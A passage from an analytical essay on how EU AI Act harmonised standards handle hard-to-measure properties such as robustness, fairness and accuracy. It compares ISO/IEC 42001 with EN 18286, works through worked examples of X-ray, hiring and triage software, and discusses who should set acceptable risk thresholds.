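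The request matches the brief well on accuracy. It warns against confusing accuracy in the Act's sense, the capability to perform the intended task, with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. Like the brief, it focuses on systems, and it requires the standards to concentrate on the specific hazards and risks of high-risk AI. These similarities are weak evidence that the brief influenced the request, because both documents build on an earlier request from 2023.

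The request covers robustness and human oversight in much less detail than the brief does. According to Annex II, its section 2.5 sets out specific requirements for human oversight, but that section contains only a general instruction to cover Article 14. The committee therefore has little guidance on two of the hardest properties to measure.

Commission officials have asked for more than the text of the request requires. In the checklist for their trial review in February 2025, they asked for reproducible tests, much as the JRC authors had wanted. The citation of EN 18286 doesn't show whether the Commission will insist on such tests for AI systems, because that standard covers only the provider's organisation. The decisions on robustness and human oversight will be more informative.

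### One requirement in four wordings

Suppose a committee wants a robustness requirement for software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It could write any of the following:

- The system shall be sufficiently robust.
- Under each of the blur, brightness and noise settings in the annex, the share of ill patients that the system detects shall fall by no more than 5 percentage points.
- The provider shall declare the largest fall in detection under the settings in the annex, and the system shall not exceed it.
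- The provider shall identify the disturbances to be expected in the intended use, test the system under each of them and justify why the remaining fall in detection is acceptable.

The ISO/IEC rule excludes the wording "sufficiently robust" because an assessor cannot verify it. One assessor might pass a system that loses 10 points and another might fail it, and neither would have made a mistake.

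With the fixed limit of 5 points, the assessor alters a set of images as the annex prescribes and counts how many ill patients the system detects. If it detects 460 of 500 on the original images and 430 on the noisy ones, detection falls from 92% to 86%, a loss of 6 points, and the system fails. The committee also has to settle how many images to use and how to treat a result close to the limit, because with 500 images chance alone could shift the measured loss by about two points. Even a clear pass doesn't show how the system performs under disturbances that are not in the annex, such as images from an older scanner, or whether a loss of 5 points is safe.

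If the provider declares the level, the assessor repeats the test and compares the result with the declaration. Suppose one provider declares a loss of 20 points and its system loses 18, while another declares 3 and its system loses 4. The first system passes and the second fails, although the second is far more robust. The assessor has verified whether each declaration is true but does not know whether either level is good enough. ISO and IEC allow suppliers to state their own values if the standard specifies how to measure them, but they call this approach unacceptable for health and safety requirements, so a declaration alone would hardly be enough for diagnostic software. The request's section on accuracy calls for both levels declared by providers and specifications that ensure an appropriate level.

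Under the duty to identify, test and justify, the assessor can check that the provider has a list of disturbances, a test record for each entry and a written justification. The assessor can also rerun some of the tests. These checks do not show whether the list is complete or whether the system is robust. If the provider did not think of older scanners, the system might miss half the ill patients on images from them, and the provider could still claim to have complied.

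The words "to be expected" and "acceptable" also bring back some of the subjectivity that the rule is meant to keep out. An assessor can verify that a justification exists, but may have no objective way to judge whether it is sound. This is a greater worry when the provider assesses itself, which the request expressly allows for. CEN's neutrality principle also requires every standard to be usable by the manufacturer, the customer or an independent body.

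A committee can make the duty much stricter without agreeing on a general measure of robustness. It could add these conditions:

- The list must include every disturbance in a minimum catalogue and every type of scanner that the instructions for use allow.
- Before testing, the provider must set a maximum acceptable loss and derive it from the harm to patients whose illness the system misses.
- The provider may not release the system if any test exceeds that maximum.

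An assessor can check most of this by comparing the list with the catalogue, the date of the limit with the date of the test, and the result with the limit. The assessor must still judge whether the provider derived the limit sensibly. This version is close to the approach the JRC paper describes for robustness, in which the standard sets the criteria and test conditions and the provider defines a metric suited to its system.

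### Whether verification needs an agreed measurement method

Premise 2 holds for outcome requirements but not for all requirements, because an assessor can verify some requirements without measuring the property they serve. The fixed limit and the declared level both depend on a test that gives the assessor and the provider nearly the same result. But an assessor can verify that a provider listed disturbances, tested for them and kept to its own limit even if specialists disagree about how to measure robustness in general. Without an agreed measurement method, an outcome requirement therefore cannot enter a standard, but some other requirements concerning the same property can.

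Even so, one could object that a process requirement covers the law only in name. Article 15 requires a robust system, but a provider can carry out every prescribed step and still end up with a fragile one. If Annex Z lists the clause under Article 15, the provider gains a presumption of conformity, and an authority with doubts has to disprove robustness without an agreed test. The Commission's 2016 procedure supports the objection. Under that procedure, a standard is defective if it claims to cover a legal requirement but provides only an assessment method and no result to achieve. It is also defective if it gives companies a choice the legislator did not provide, or if following it does not ensure compliance with the law.

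The strength of the objection depends on the article. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which the request describes as a continuous, iterative process, and Article 17 requires a quality management system. A process requirement can cover the substance of both. Article 15, however, requires a result, which a duty only to test and justify does not secure. The objection therefore succeeds if a standard relies on such a duty to claim full coverage of Article 15.

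The objection is weaker against the stricter version, which does set a result, because the loss must stay below a limit that the provider fixed in advance. The provider still chooses the limit, but the legislators left room for a choice when they wrote "appropriate level". The European Union's (2012) regulation on standardisation says that essential requirements "should be precisely defined" so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them, but Article 15 gives no figure for robustness. A committee that leaves the figure to the provider is therefore not contradicting one, though critics could still object that the committee allows lax limits.

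The Commission can also accept a standard in part. Under the 2016 procedure, it can, in justified cases, cite a standard with a notice that excludes the presumption of conformity for any legal requirement the standard does not sufficiently satisfy. For the X-ray software, such a notice could exclude the presumption for the level of robustness required by Article 15. The provider could still use the standard to organise its testing, but would have to convince the authorities by other means that its level of robustness was appropriate.

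## Requirements on the provider's process: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited for the AI Act, consists of requirements on how a provider plans, tests, records and reviews its work. Such documents are called management-system standards, and companies have used them for decades. *AI management standard*, a page from the Estonian standards body EVS, groups ISO/IEC 42001 with older standards on quality (ISO 9001), environmental management (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

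A management-system standard can cover a property with no agreed measurement method because it leaves the company to decide what the property means and how to test for it. An auditor then checks whether the company has followed its own decisions. A hypothetical company that sells software for ranking job applicants can illustrate how much assurance this provides about one property, fairness.

### Fairness under ISO/IEC 42001

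*ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, describes the standard's structure as plan-do-check-act, in which a company makes a plan, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

The company starts planning by recording who has an interest in its software (applicants, employers, regulators), which laws apply, and which products and departments the management system covers. A certificate covers only those products and departments, so a company can obtain one while leaving out its most troublesome product.

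Top management then issues an AI policy and the company sets objectives. Suppose the policy promises fair treatment of applicants, and one objective is to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. ISO/IEC 42001 requires objectives to be measurable only where this is practicable, so a company that finds fairness too hard to measure may instead write "reduce unfair outcomes" and still conform.

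In the risk assessment, the company lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely each event is and how bad it would be for the organisation, for individuals and for society. A separate impact assessment covers the software's effects on people, for example on women who return to work after a career break, and the company must consider those findings in its risk assessment. Ratings such as "medium" and "high" are enough. The method must give consistent and comparable results when the company repeats it, but two companies need not rate the same risk alike.

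To reduce the risks, the company selects controls and compares them with the 38 listed in Annex A of the standard. It may leave out a listed control if it writes down why, and it may add its own. Several of the listed controls are relevant to fairness, including those on data quality, testing and monitoring the system in use. The control on testing requires the company to define its test measures and the criteria for using them, but it does not name a measure.

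Finally, the company audits itself, reports to top management and corrects failures. If a quarterly test shows that the selection rate for women has fallen to 70% of the rate for men, the company must record this, look for the cause, act and check whether the action worked.

According to SureCloud's *EU AI Act vs ISO 42001*, accredited certification bodies award certificates after a third-party audit, and no regulator requires a company to have one. The audit normally has two stages. The auditors first read the documents, then interview staff and examine a sample of records. The certificate runs for three years, and the auditors return at least once a year. In this case they would ask for the fairness objective, the impact assessment and the test reports, and ask who dealt with the 70% result. If the company had set the target but never run the test, they would record a nonconformity, which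 the company would have to correct to get or keep its certificate.

This audit misses much of what matters to an applicant. Suppose the company's software behaves like the system in the earlier hiring example, which makes no errors but selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Its selection rate for women is 60% of the rate for men, so the company misses its target and has to act. A competitor with identical software could define fairness as equal error rates and report a perfect result. Both companies can be certified once the first has dealt with its failure. An auditor might question the competitor's choice of formula, but the standard offers no basis for rejecting it. The auditor also doesn't normally rerun the test. If neither company considered applicants over 55 in its impact assessment, probably nobody will check how the software treats them.

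The international rules for certification bodies prohibit a company with a certified management system from putting the certification mark on a product, because buyers might think the product itself had been approved.

### Why the Commission asked for a different standard

The Commission declined to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard available by late 2023, for Article 17 of the AI Act, although accepting it could have saved years. It declined mainly because the standard and the Act are meant to protect different things. JRC researchers called the standard "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but thought that a European standard could refer to some of the clauses in ISO/IEC 42001.

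The difference lies partly in the meaning of risk. ISO's management-system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation manages to meet its own objectives. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 that went to public enquiry in October 2025, follows the Act in defining risk by harm, including damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. Suppose the ranking software treats some applicants unfairly, the company expects to lose €50,000 in legal claims, and a repair would cost €400,000. A company that considers only its own objectives would leave the software as it is. Under the Act, it could not justify that decision by the money saved, because the harm falls on the applicants.

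ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider effects on individuals and society, so the contrast is less sharp than critics sometimes suggest. But the company still sets its own criteria for which risks to accept, and the standard does not hold those criteria to any legal minimum.

Another obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose from a list of controls. Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not let providers decide arbitrarily in this way. If two providers could follow the same standard but take on different duties, a presumption of conformity would mean something different for each.

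ISO/IEC 42001 also has clear gaps. The law firm Freshfields points out that the standard has no specific rules for reporting to European authorities and does not ban any AI practice, only requiring a company to find out whether other rules do. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* adds that the standard focuses on how an organisation works, whereas the Act addresses particular AI systems.

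| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Responsible management of AI under the organisation's own policy | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Objectives | Measurable where practicable | Verifiable, "as applicable" |
| Controls | Selected by the organisation, with reasons for exclusions | Requirements apply to every provider |
| Serious incidents | No EU reporting deadlines | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the incident |
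| Outside assessment | Voluntary certification | Depends on the type of AI system |

According to notes in the draft, JTC 21 took clauses on policy, objectives and the correction of failures from ISO/IEC 42001, changing some of them. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* concludes that most organisations with an existing management system can adapt it rather than build another. But CMS also notes that the draft follows Article 17 instead of ISO's usual structure and focuses on the conformity of each AI system rather than the general capability of the organisation.

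### Fairness under EN 18286

The details that follow come from the October 2025 draft. The published text, EN 18286:2026, may differ from it.

Under EN 18286, the company that ranks job applicants would first write a strategy for regulatory compliance. For each essential requirement in Articles 9 to 15, it would select one or more routes: a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard, or its own solution. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, and no harmonised standard on this has been cited, so the company would have to use another standard or its own solution. It must then justify the choice in the technical documentation and supply objective evidence that the requirement is met. It cannot leave out a requirement by giving reasons, as it could with a control under ISO/IEC 42001.

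It then translates the law into requirements for the software. These must be complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate, and must cover accuracy, robustness, human oversight and data governance, among other things. For example, "The software shall be fair" would be rejected as ambiguous, but "The selection rate for women shall be at least 80% of the rate for men" would be acceptable, as would a requirement for equal error rates.

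The company then writes test procedures that are reproducible and suited to the intended purpose. It sets "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, so the criteria don't have to be numerical. Verification checks whether the software meets its specifications, while validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose. The clause on validation repeats the quoted phrase but omits the word "verifiable". This may be a drafting accident, but it loosens the requirement where the company has to show that it chose a sensible measure of fairness.

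Once the software is on sale, the company has to monitor it for as long as anyone uses it. The company has to track whether its safeguards work, using "qualitative or quantitative indicators" and feedback, including from the people affected. Where applicable, it also has to define what counts as a breach, such as a single event or a drift beyond a set tolerance. For instance, it might count three months in a row below 80%, or a credible complaint from one rejected applicant. These draft requirements could reveal a problem that the company missed before release, such as poor treatment of applicants over 55, provided those applicants complain or employers pass on the data.

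CEN-CENELEC included even risks to fundamental rights, the property furthest from measurement, by using wide definitions. A note to the definition of severity says that it "does not imply numerical measure". Another note lists ways to verify how a provider handles such risks, including consulting the people who may be affected, testing in real conditions and having independent experts review the work. Objective evidence can therefore be a record of what the experts examined and concluded. The draft rejects premise 2 in practice, because it treats a requirement as verified although nobody has measured the property.

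The drawback is that some of the most useful activities are optional. A provider "should consider" consulting interested parties, which is a recommendation, and the detailed procedure is in an informative annex, so an auditor could not fault the company for never speaking to a job applicant.

### What Annex ZA claims

The draft's Annex ZA, its version of Annex Z, matches clauses to the points of Article 17(1), from the compliance strategy to the accountability of management. It also lists Article 72, on post-market monitoring, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation, as covered. It explicitly excludes Article 17(2), under which providers apply the rules in proportion to their size. For risk management, the presumption of conformity holds only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9.

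Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 are not listed separately. To conform to the standard, the company must write requirements for robustness and human oversight, but conforming gives it no presumption that its software is robust or that people can oversee it effectively. If an authority suspects that the software discriminates, conformity supports the company's case that it had proper procedures for design and testing, but does not settle whether the data met Article 10.

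The objection to process requirements that are meant to cover Article 15 does not apply to EN 18286, because its claimed coverage is limited to Article 17, which itself requires a process. This result neither fully supports nor fully refutes the four-step argument. Properties without an agreed measurement method have entered a cited standard as subjects the provider must address, but the presumption of conformity does not extend to them.

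### Whether a conforming provider can sell an unsafe system

Critics of management-system standards object that a company can follow every clause and still sell a bad product. The draft of EN 18286 partly guards against this. It defines quality as compliance with the law rather than customer satisfaction, and treats a quality management system as effective only if the AI systems under it also meet the applicable requirements. A provider whose software discriminates could therefore not call its management system effective. But someone must first establish that the software discriminates, and where no agreed test exists, that finding depends on the measure the provider chose.

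Supporters reply that EN 18286 was never meant to do this alone. CEN and CENELEC present it as part of a suite of standards, and CMS describes it as a framework that standards on particular topics fit into. On this view, EN 18286 ensures that a company runs a robustness test and acts on the result, while another standard specifies the test. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to the text and expects it to strengthen safeguards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports ANEC's view that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified".

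The reply accurately describes the design. Its weakness is that the companion standards on bias, accuracy and risk are still drafts and have the measurement problem that EN 18286 avoids. If they also let the provider choose the measure, the suite will contain no fixed test of the product.

Other parts of the conformity assessment may help. For AI in products that already need third-party assessment, such as many medical devices, the British standards body BSI (2026) lists a review of the technical documentation and verification of models and datasets alongside the assessment of the quality management system. An outsider therefore examines the product as well as the procedures. For most systems in the sensitive fields of Annex III, including hiring software, Smith explains that providers check their own quality management systems, and that assessment by an independent body is mainly for biometric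 identification. So the company with the ranking software could claim conformity with EN 18286 without an outside audit, but it would need one if it chose to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### What certification has changed in other fields

ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old and EN 18286 was published only this year, so the best evidence on whether management systems change outcomes comes from older standards. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies can mislead, because careful companies find certification easier and are more likely to seek it. Certified factories, for example, may have had fewer accidents even before they were certified.

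Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) addressed this problem in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, a study of OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001. They linked records from large certification companies to US government data on injuries. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to become certified. After certification, cases of injury and illness also fell by about 20% compared with similar workplaces. This is a substantial effect, but the method cannot fully rule out that managers sought certification when they had already decided to spend more on safety.

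Earlier research was less conclusive. Robson and colleagues (2007), in their review *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, found mostly favourable results but judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. It found that adopters were far more likely to stay in business, and that surviving adopters grew faster in sales and employment. Injury rates fell only slightly, and total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so these injury results do not show that it failed at its purpose. They do suggest that a management system most benefits the goals it is built around, which supports the Commission's reluctance to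 rely on a standard built around the organisation's own policy.

The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to air pollution law. Using a statistical model that accounted for each facility's decision to join, it found that certification improved compliance with the law. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that many had adopted the standard ceremonially, keeping their documents in order for the auditor but changing little in their daily work. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities with the same ISO 14001 certificate, those that had put the standard into practice thoroughly had better environmental performance afterwards than those that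 had done so superficially.

These studies suggest that process requirements are more than paperwork, but their findings apply only partly to AI. Injuries can be counted, and air pollution law has limits that inspectors enforce. Outsiders could therefore check the results that the management systems were meant to produce, and researchers could tell whether the systems had succeeded. To find out whether EN 18286 makes hiring software fairer, a researcher would first have to choose whether to measure fairness by selection rates or error rates, and the answer might depend on that choice.

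The companies in the studies also differ from providers of high-risk AI. Most had volunteered, some under pressure from customers, whereas the providers must have a quality management system whether they believe in it or not. *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) examines real and symbolic adoption in a survey of ISO 9000 certified companies in China. Companies followed the standard more faithfully when their customers monitored them and could penalise them. Job applicants cannot monitor or penalise the maker of the software that ranks them, so under the self-assessment route the pressure would have to come from employers and the authorities.

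## Requirements that let the provider choose the metric and the threshold

EN 18286 lets the maker of hiring software decide what fairness means and how much of it is enough. The companion standards will deal with the AI system itself, but so far their drafts also mostly leave both decisions to the provider, who must choose, justify and declare a metric and meet a limit it sets itself. Such a requirement can be verified, as the X-ray example showed, but it is harder to decide whether the provider should set the limit.

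### What the Act leaves open

Article 9(8) of the AI Act obliges the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Otherwise, a provider could try ten measures and report the most flattering one. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. The most natural reading is a limit on how often the system may err, ideally with a margin for chance, such as 95% confidence that the system finds at least 85% of ill patients.

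Article 9(5) requires the residual risk, which remains after the provider has added its safeguards, to be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not specify who judges the risk or what level is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer (the hospital, employer or agency that uses the system).

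*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Annex IV of the Act also requires the provider to list its metrics in the technical documentation, justify them for the particular system, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. But neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes which metric to use in a given context or what form the justification should take.

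### Three triage systems and 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which patients a doctor should see immediately. Of 10,000 patients, 100 are seriously ill. System A labels every patient healthy. System B has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the ill patients) and a specificity of 95% (it clears 95% of the healthy ones). System C flags more patients, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 80%.

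| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 | 90 | 98 |
| Ill patients missed | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 94.95% | 80.18% |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | 50% | 92.5% | 89% |

System A ranks first on overall accuracy and C ranks last. The order is reversed on sensitivity, and B ranks first on balanced accuracy. All of these figures are correct and reproducible, as in the earlier screening example. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give a real example, a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well.

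Overall accuracy gives a missed patient and a false alarm equal weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss avoiding this by multiplying one type of error by a factor U. If a missed patient counts as much as U false alarms, the total harm is 100U for system A, 10U + 495 for B and 2U + 1,980 for C. B is therefore better than A if U is above 5.5, and C is better than B if U is above about 186. A hospital that prefers C to B on these grounds has implicitly decided that one missed patient is worse than about 186 false alarms. Some people would reject the calculation because it puts a patient's death and the efficiency of the health service on the same scale.

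The ranking also depends on what share of the patients are ill. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, A's accuracy falls to 90% while B's hardly changes, at 94.5%, so B now ranks higher on accuracy too. If a general standard set a pass mark of 95% accuracy, A would pass in the first hospital and B would fail in both settings.

After choosing a metric, the provider still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If B finds 90 of the 100 ill patients in a test, the provider can be 95% confident only that B's true sensitivity is above roughly 84%. B would then fail if the provider had to show, with 95% confidence, a sensitivity of at least 85%. If B found 900 of 1,000, the lower bound would be about 88% and it would pass. A provider that ignored this uncertainty and compared only the observed 90% with the threshold could pass B on the smaller test.

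Results for particular groups are even less certain. If the test includes only 20 ill patients over 80 and B finds 18 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers need very large datasets to balance their test data by sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome at once, or must accept an imperfect balance that can hide poor results for combined groups, such as black women. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 100 ill patients would average 2.5 per combination.

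### What more data could settle

Studies could resolve some of the uncertainty about these systems. For example, the hospital may not know how B performs on patients who arrive at night, how many missed patients return in time for treatment, or how long a doctor needs to clear a false alarm.

Suppose the studies are done, and each false alarm takes a doctor 20 minutes. If doctors switched from B to C, they would find eight more ill patients but also handle 1,485 more false alarms, which would take 495 hours they would otherwise spend on other patients. Two doctors can accept all these figures and still disagree about whether to switch, and they can't find out which of them is right by testing the software further.

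Legal wording does not remove the choice either. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, examined the Commission's original proposal for the Act, which required providers to reduce residual risks "as far as possible". They argued that this criterion is unworkable, especially if authorities interpret it narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgements involved. The criterion is difficult to apply in the triage example because a provider can always reduce missed cases to zero by flagging all 10,000 patients, which makes the software useless. The final Act requires reduction as far as "technically feasible", which is hardly easier to apply to such a trade-off.

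Some choices of metric are mistakes rather than value judgements. For a serious illness, few people would defend a value of U below 5.5, so a provider that prefers A because of its 99% accuracy has made a mistake. A standard could rule out such mistakes without deciding between B and C. For instance, when one outcome is rare, it could forbid overall accuracy as the only metric and require sensitivity and specificity to be reported separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also favour separate reporting, because a combined score builds in a weighting of the errors that is hard for an outside assessor to extract. A standard could also require the provider to state how many false alarms it treated as equal to one missed patient, so that an authority or a hospital could dispute that number directly.

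### What the drafts leave to the provider

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers "to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable ..." (scope, May 2026 text in the iTeh Standards catalogue). The provider needs a policy for setting the criteria, criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, and a process for updating them. It must also write a test plan, control the risks in a prescribed order of priority and evaluate the remaining risk.

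"Objective" here appears to mean that somebody else could check whether the system meets the criterion. "The system shall find at least 85% of ill patients" is objective in this sense, and would still be if the threshold were 60%. One annex to the draft covers evidence for how the provider established its criteria. Another covers fundamental rights, including deciding which interferences with those rights are acceptable. Both annexes are informative, so a provider could disregard them and still conform.

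The draft standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), leaves less to the provider. The provider determines what level of traceability suits the system's intended purpose, but it must also evaluate each hazardous situation against a table, and the committee has already decided which duties follow from the answers. If a situation could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. If a missed tumour typically comes to light after two years, the provider of a triage system could not delete its logs after six months.

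For remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), the draft has separate clauses on recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. The committee could be this specific because the AI Act itself lists these items.

JTC 21 has rearranged the rest of this series, so older descriptions no longer match the part numbers. It first planned one part on logging, transparency and human oversight, and another on accuracy and robustness. The Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA still refers to prEN 18229-2 by its accuracy and robustness title in its guide on accuracy. Part 1 now covers only logging and went to enquiry on 28 May 2026. Accuracy has moved to Part 4, a general text. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records a German project for Part 4 that began on 4 August 2026.

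Part 4 will probably leave the metric and the threshold to the provider. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as not specific to any sector, and a single required sensitivity could hardly suit both triage software and exam-marking software. The Commission also requested standards under which providers select and declare their own metrics. When accuracy and robustness still shared a document, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected it to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document. They predicted that standards would support "procedural compliance" and leave the value choices to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

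Article 14 already gives the provider much of the choice on human oversight, since it requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For bias, the Act requires accuracy figures for relevant groups but sets no limit on the differences between them. If system B finds 92% of ill men and 86% of ill women, the provider must document both figures. The provider will also decide whether a gap of six percentage points is acceptable, unless prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, sets a limit or names a formula.

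### Acceptable risk in medical devices

The approach in prEN 18228 comes from risk management for medical devices. The draft's sentence on objective criteria closely follows the scope of ISO 14971, the international standard in that field, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". The draft also takes its definition of a risk management file from that standard.

Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer's top management sets a policy on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer turns that policy into criteria before it evaluates the device. An infusion pump maker might decide that a fault which could seriously injure a patient is unacceptable if it occurs more than once in a million uses. The manufacturer then estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and adds safeguards where the risk exceeds the criteria. If a risk remains too high and further safeguards are not practicable, the manufacturer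 may go ahead only if the medical benefits outweigh the risk. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the remaining risks together.

Regulators have relied on ISO 14971 for two decades, which is good evidence that a standard can work without stating acceptable risk levels. But medical device manufacturers have never had full discretion over which risks to accept. Annexes to the 2012 European edition warned that EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, whatever their own criteria allowed. Other standards also set many of the limits that ISO 14971 omits. For example, the basic safety standard for electrical medical equipment limits the current that may leak into a patient, with a limit ten times stricter for parts that may touch the heart. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent body reviews the manufacturer's file, including the reasons for accepting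 the remaining risks.

No companion standard for hiring software limits the difference in selection rates between groups, and the provider normally assesses itself. There is also less shared experience to judge hiring software against than there is for pumps. Incident reports and clinical studies show what a good pump can achieve, so a manufacturer that accepts far more faults than its competitors will have trouble explaining why.

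The comparison also fails because the people who bear the risk are not always the ones who benefit. A patient bears the risk of a treatment but usually gets the benefit too, so a doctor can weigh the two for the same person. Hiring software saves the employer time, but the harm falls on the rejected applicant. ISO 14971 has no rule for weighing one person's benefit against another's harm, and a provider paid by employers is poorly suited to set one. The triage system is an intermediate case. Patients benefit from faster treatment, but the hospital that buys the software also has to deal with false alarms, and the patients it misses are harmed.

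### Thresholds set by law for construction products

EU law on construction products divides the decisions differently. Under the Construction Products Regulation of 2011, which a 2024 regulation is gradually replacing, harmonised standards supply the methods for measuring a product's performance. The Commission can set classes of performance and minimum levels in a delegated act, a legal instrument that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

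Fire behaviour is the best-known example. The Commission has defined classes from A1, for products that hardly contribute to a fire, to F. The class of a wall panel depends largely on a test in which a laboratory burns a sample in a corner and calculates how fast the fire grows. The limit is 120 watts per second for class B, 250 for class C and 750 for class D. National building rules determine which class a builder needs in places such as escape routes. The manufacturer declares the class of its panel but chooses neither the test nor the limits.

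This arrangement separates measurement from value judgements much more clearly than the AI drafts do. Engineers on a standards committee work out how to measure fire growth, and public authorities decide how much of it is acceptable in a stairwell. A country that wants to be stricter can require a higher class without changing the test.

The same approach could work for triage software. A legal act might define a class that requires a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 85%, while a standard prescribes the test data and the statistics. Health authorities could then require that class for emergency departments and accept a lower one elsewhere. The provider would know before trying to sell systems B and C that both fail to qualify, B because it finds too few ill patients and C because it raises too many false alarms.

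Performance classes of this sort require a test that gives the same result in different laboratories. They are realistic for classification accuracy and perhaps for robustness to a named disturbance, but premature for the effectiveness of human oversight. They would also take a lot of work, because high-risk AI has many uses and a class for triage would not apply to credit scoring. The legislators did not write performance classes into Article 15.

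### Whether a standards committee should decide

If a threshold expresses a value judgement, it matters who sets it. Critics of the European system argue that a standards committee is the wrong body to do so, particularly where fundamental rights are at stake. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based partly on interviews with more than ten people active in AI standardisation, objects that private organisations write rules with legal status while independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and underfunded. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, acknowledges that the system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards in three decades but calls it ill-equipped for newer challenges such as the risks of AI to consumers.

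The argument does not depend on bad faith. An engineer may know better than anyone how to estimate a false alarm rate but have no special authority to decide how many rejected applicants are acceptable in exchange for faster hiring. The argument also leaves room for standards on AI. The legal scholars Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for them in encouraging good practice in AI governance, which a committee can do without deciding what level of harm is acceptable.

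Defenders of the system can point out that committees scrutinise drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry vote in January. It had too little support both by number of national members and by the population-weighted count, and it drew 1,288 comments. Its drafters therefore had to defend and revise the text before CEN and CENELEC approved it in July. But national standards bodies cast the votes, so this is stronger evidence of scrutiny among standardisers than of democratic control.

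Outsiders also struggle to find out who argued for what. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission for the agendas and minutes of one JTC 21 working group and for the experts' affiliations. According to the Commission's account to the Ombudsman, its services replied in August 2025 that they did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The campaign group wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with published affiliations, declared interests, public minutes and a balanced membership.

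In a letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman noted that in March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) repeats her November call for more openness, but her decision contains only suggestions, so the Commission can decline. The legal framework may change anyway. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports for the industry group OpenForum Europe that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012.

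More openness in committees would help the public judge the thresholds that committees set, but not those set by providers, which are harder to see. A committee has to hold a public enquiry, whereas a provider that accepts ten missed patients in every hundred records its reasons in technical documentation, which authorities can demand but patients cannot. The deployer sees the declared accuracy but not necessarily the reasoning. The objection to committees therefore supports giving the choice to a public body rather than to companies. That body could be the legislature, a sector regulator or the Commission, through its own common specifications. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, has suggested a benchmarking institute that would address the questions JTC 21 avoids and add more substantive standards to the committee's procedural ones.

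### General methods with sector thresholds

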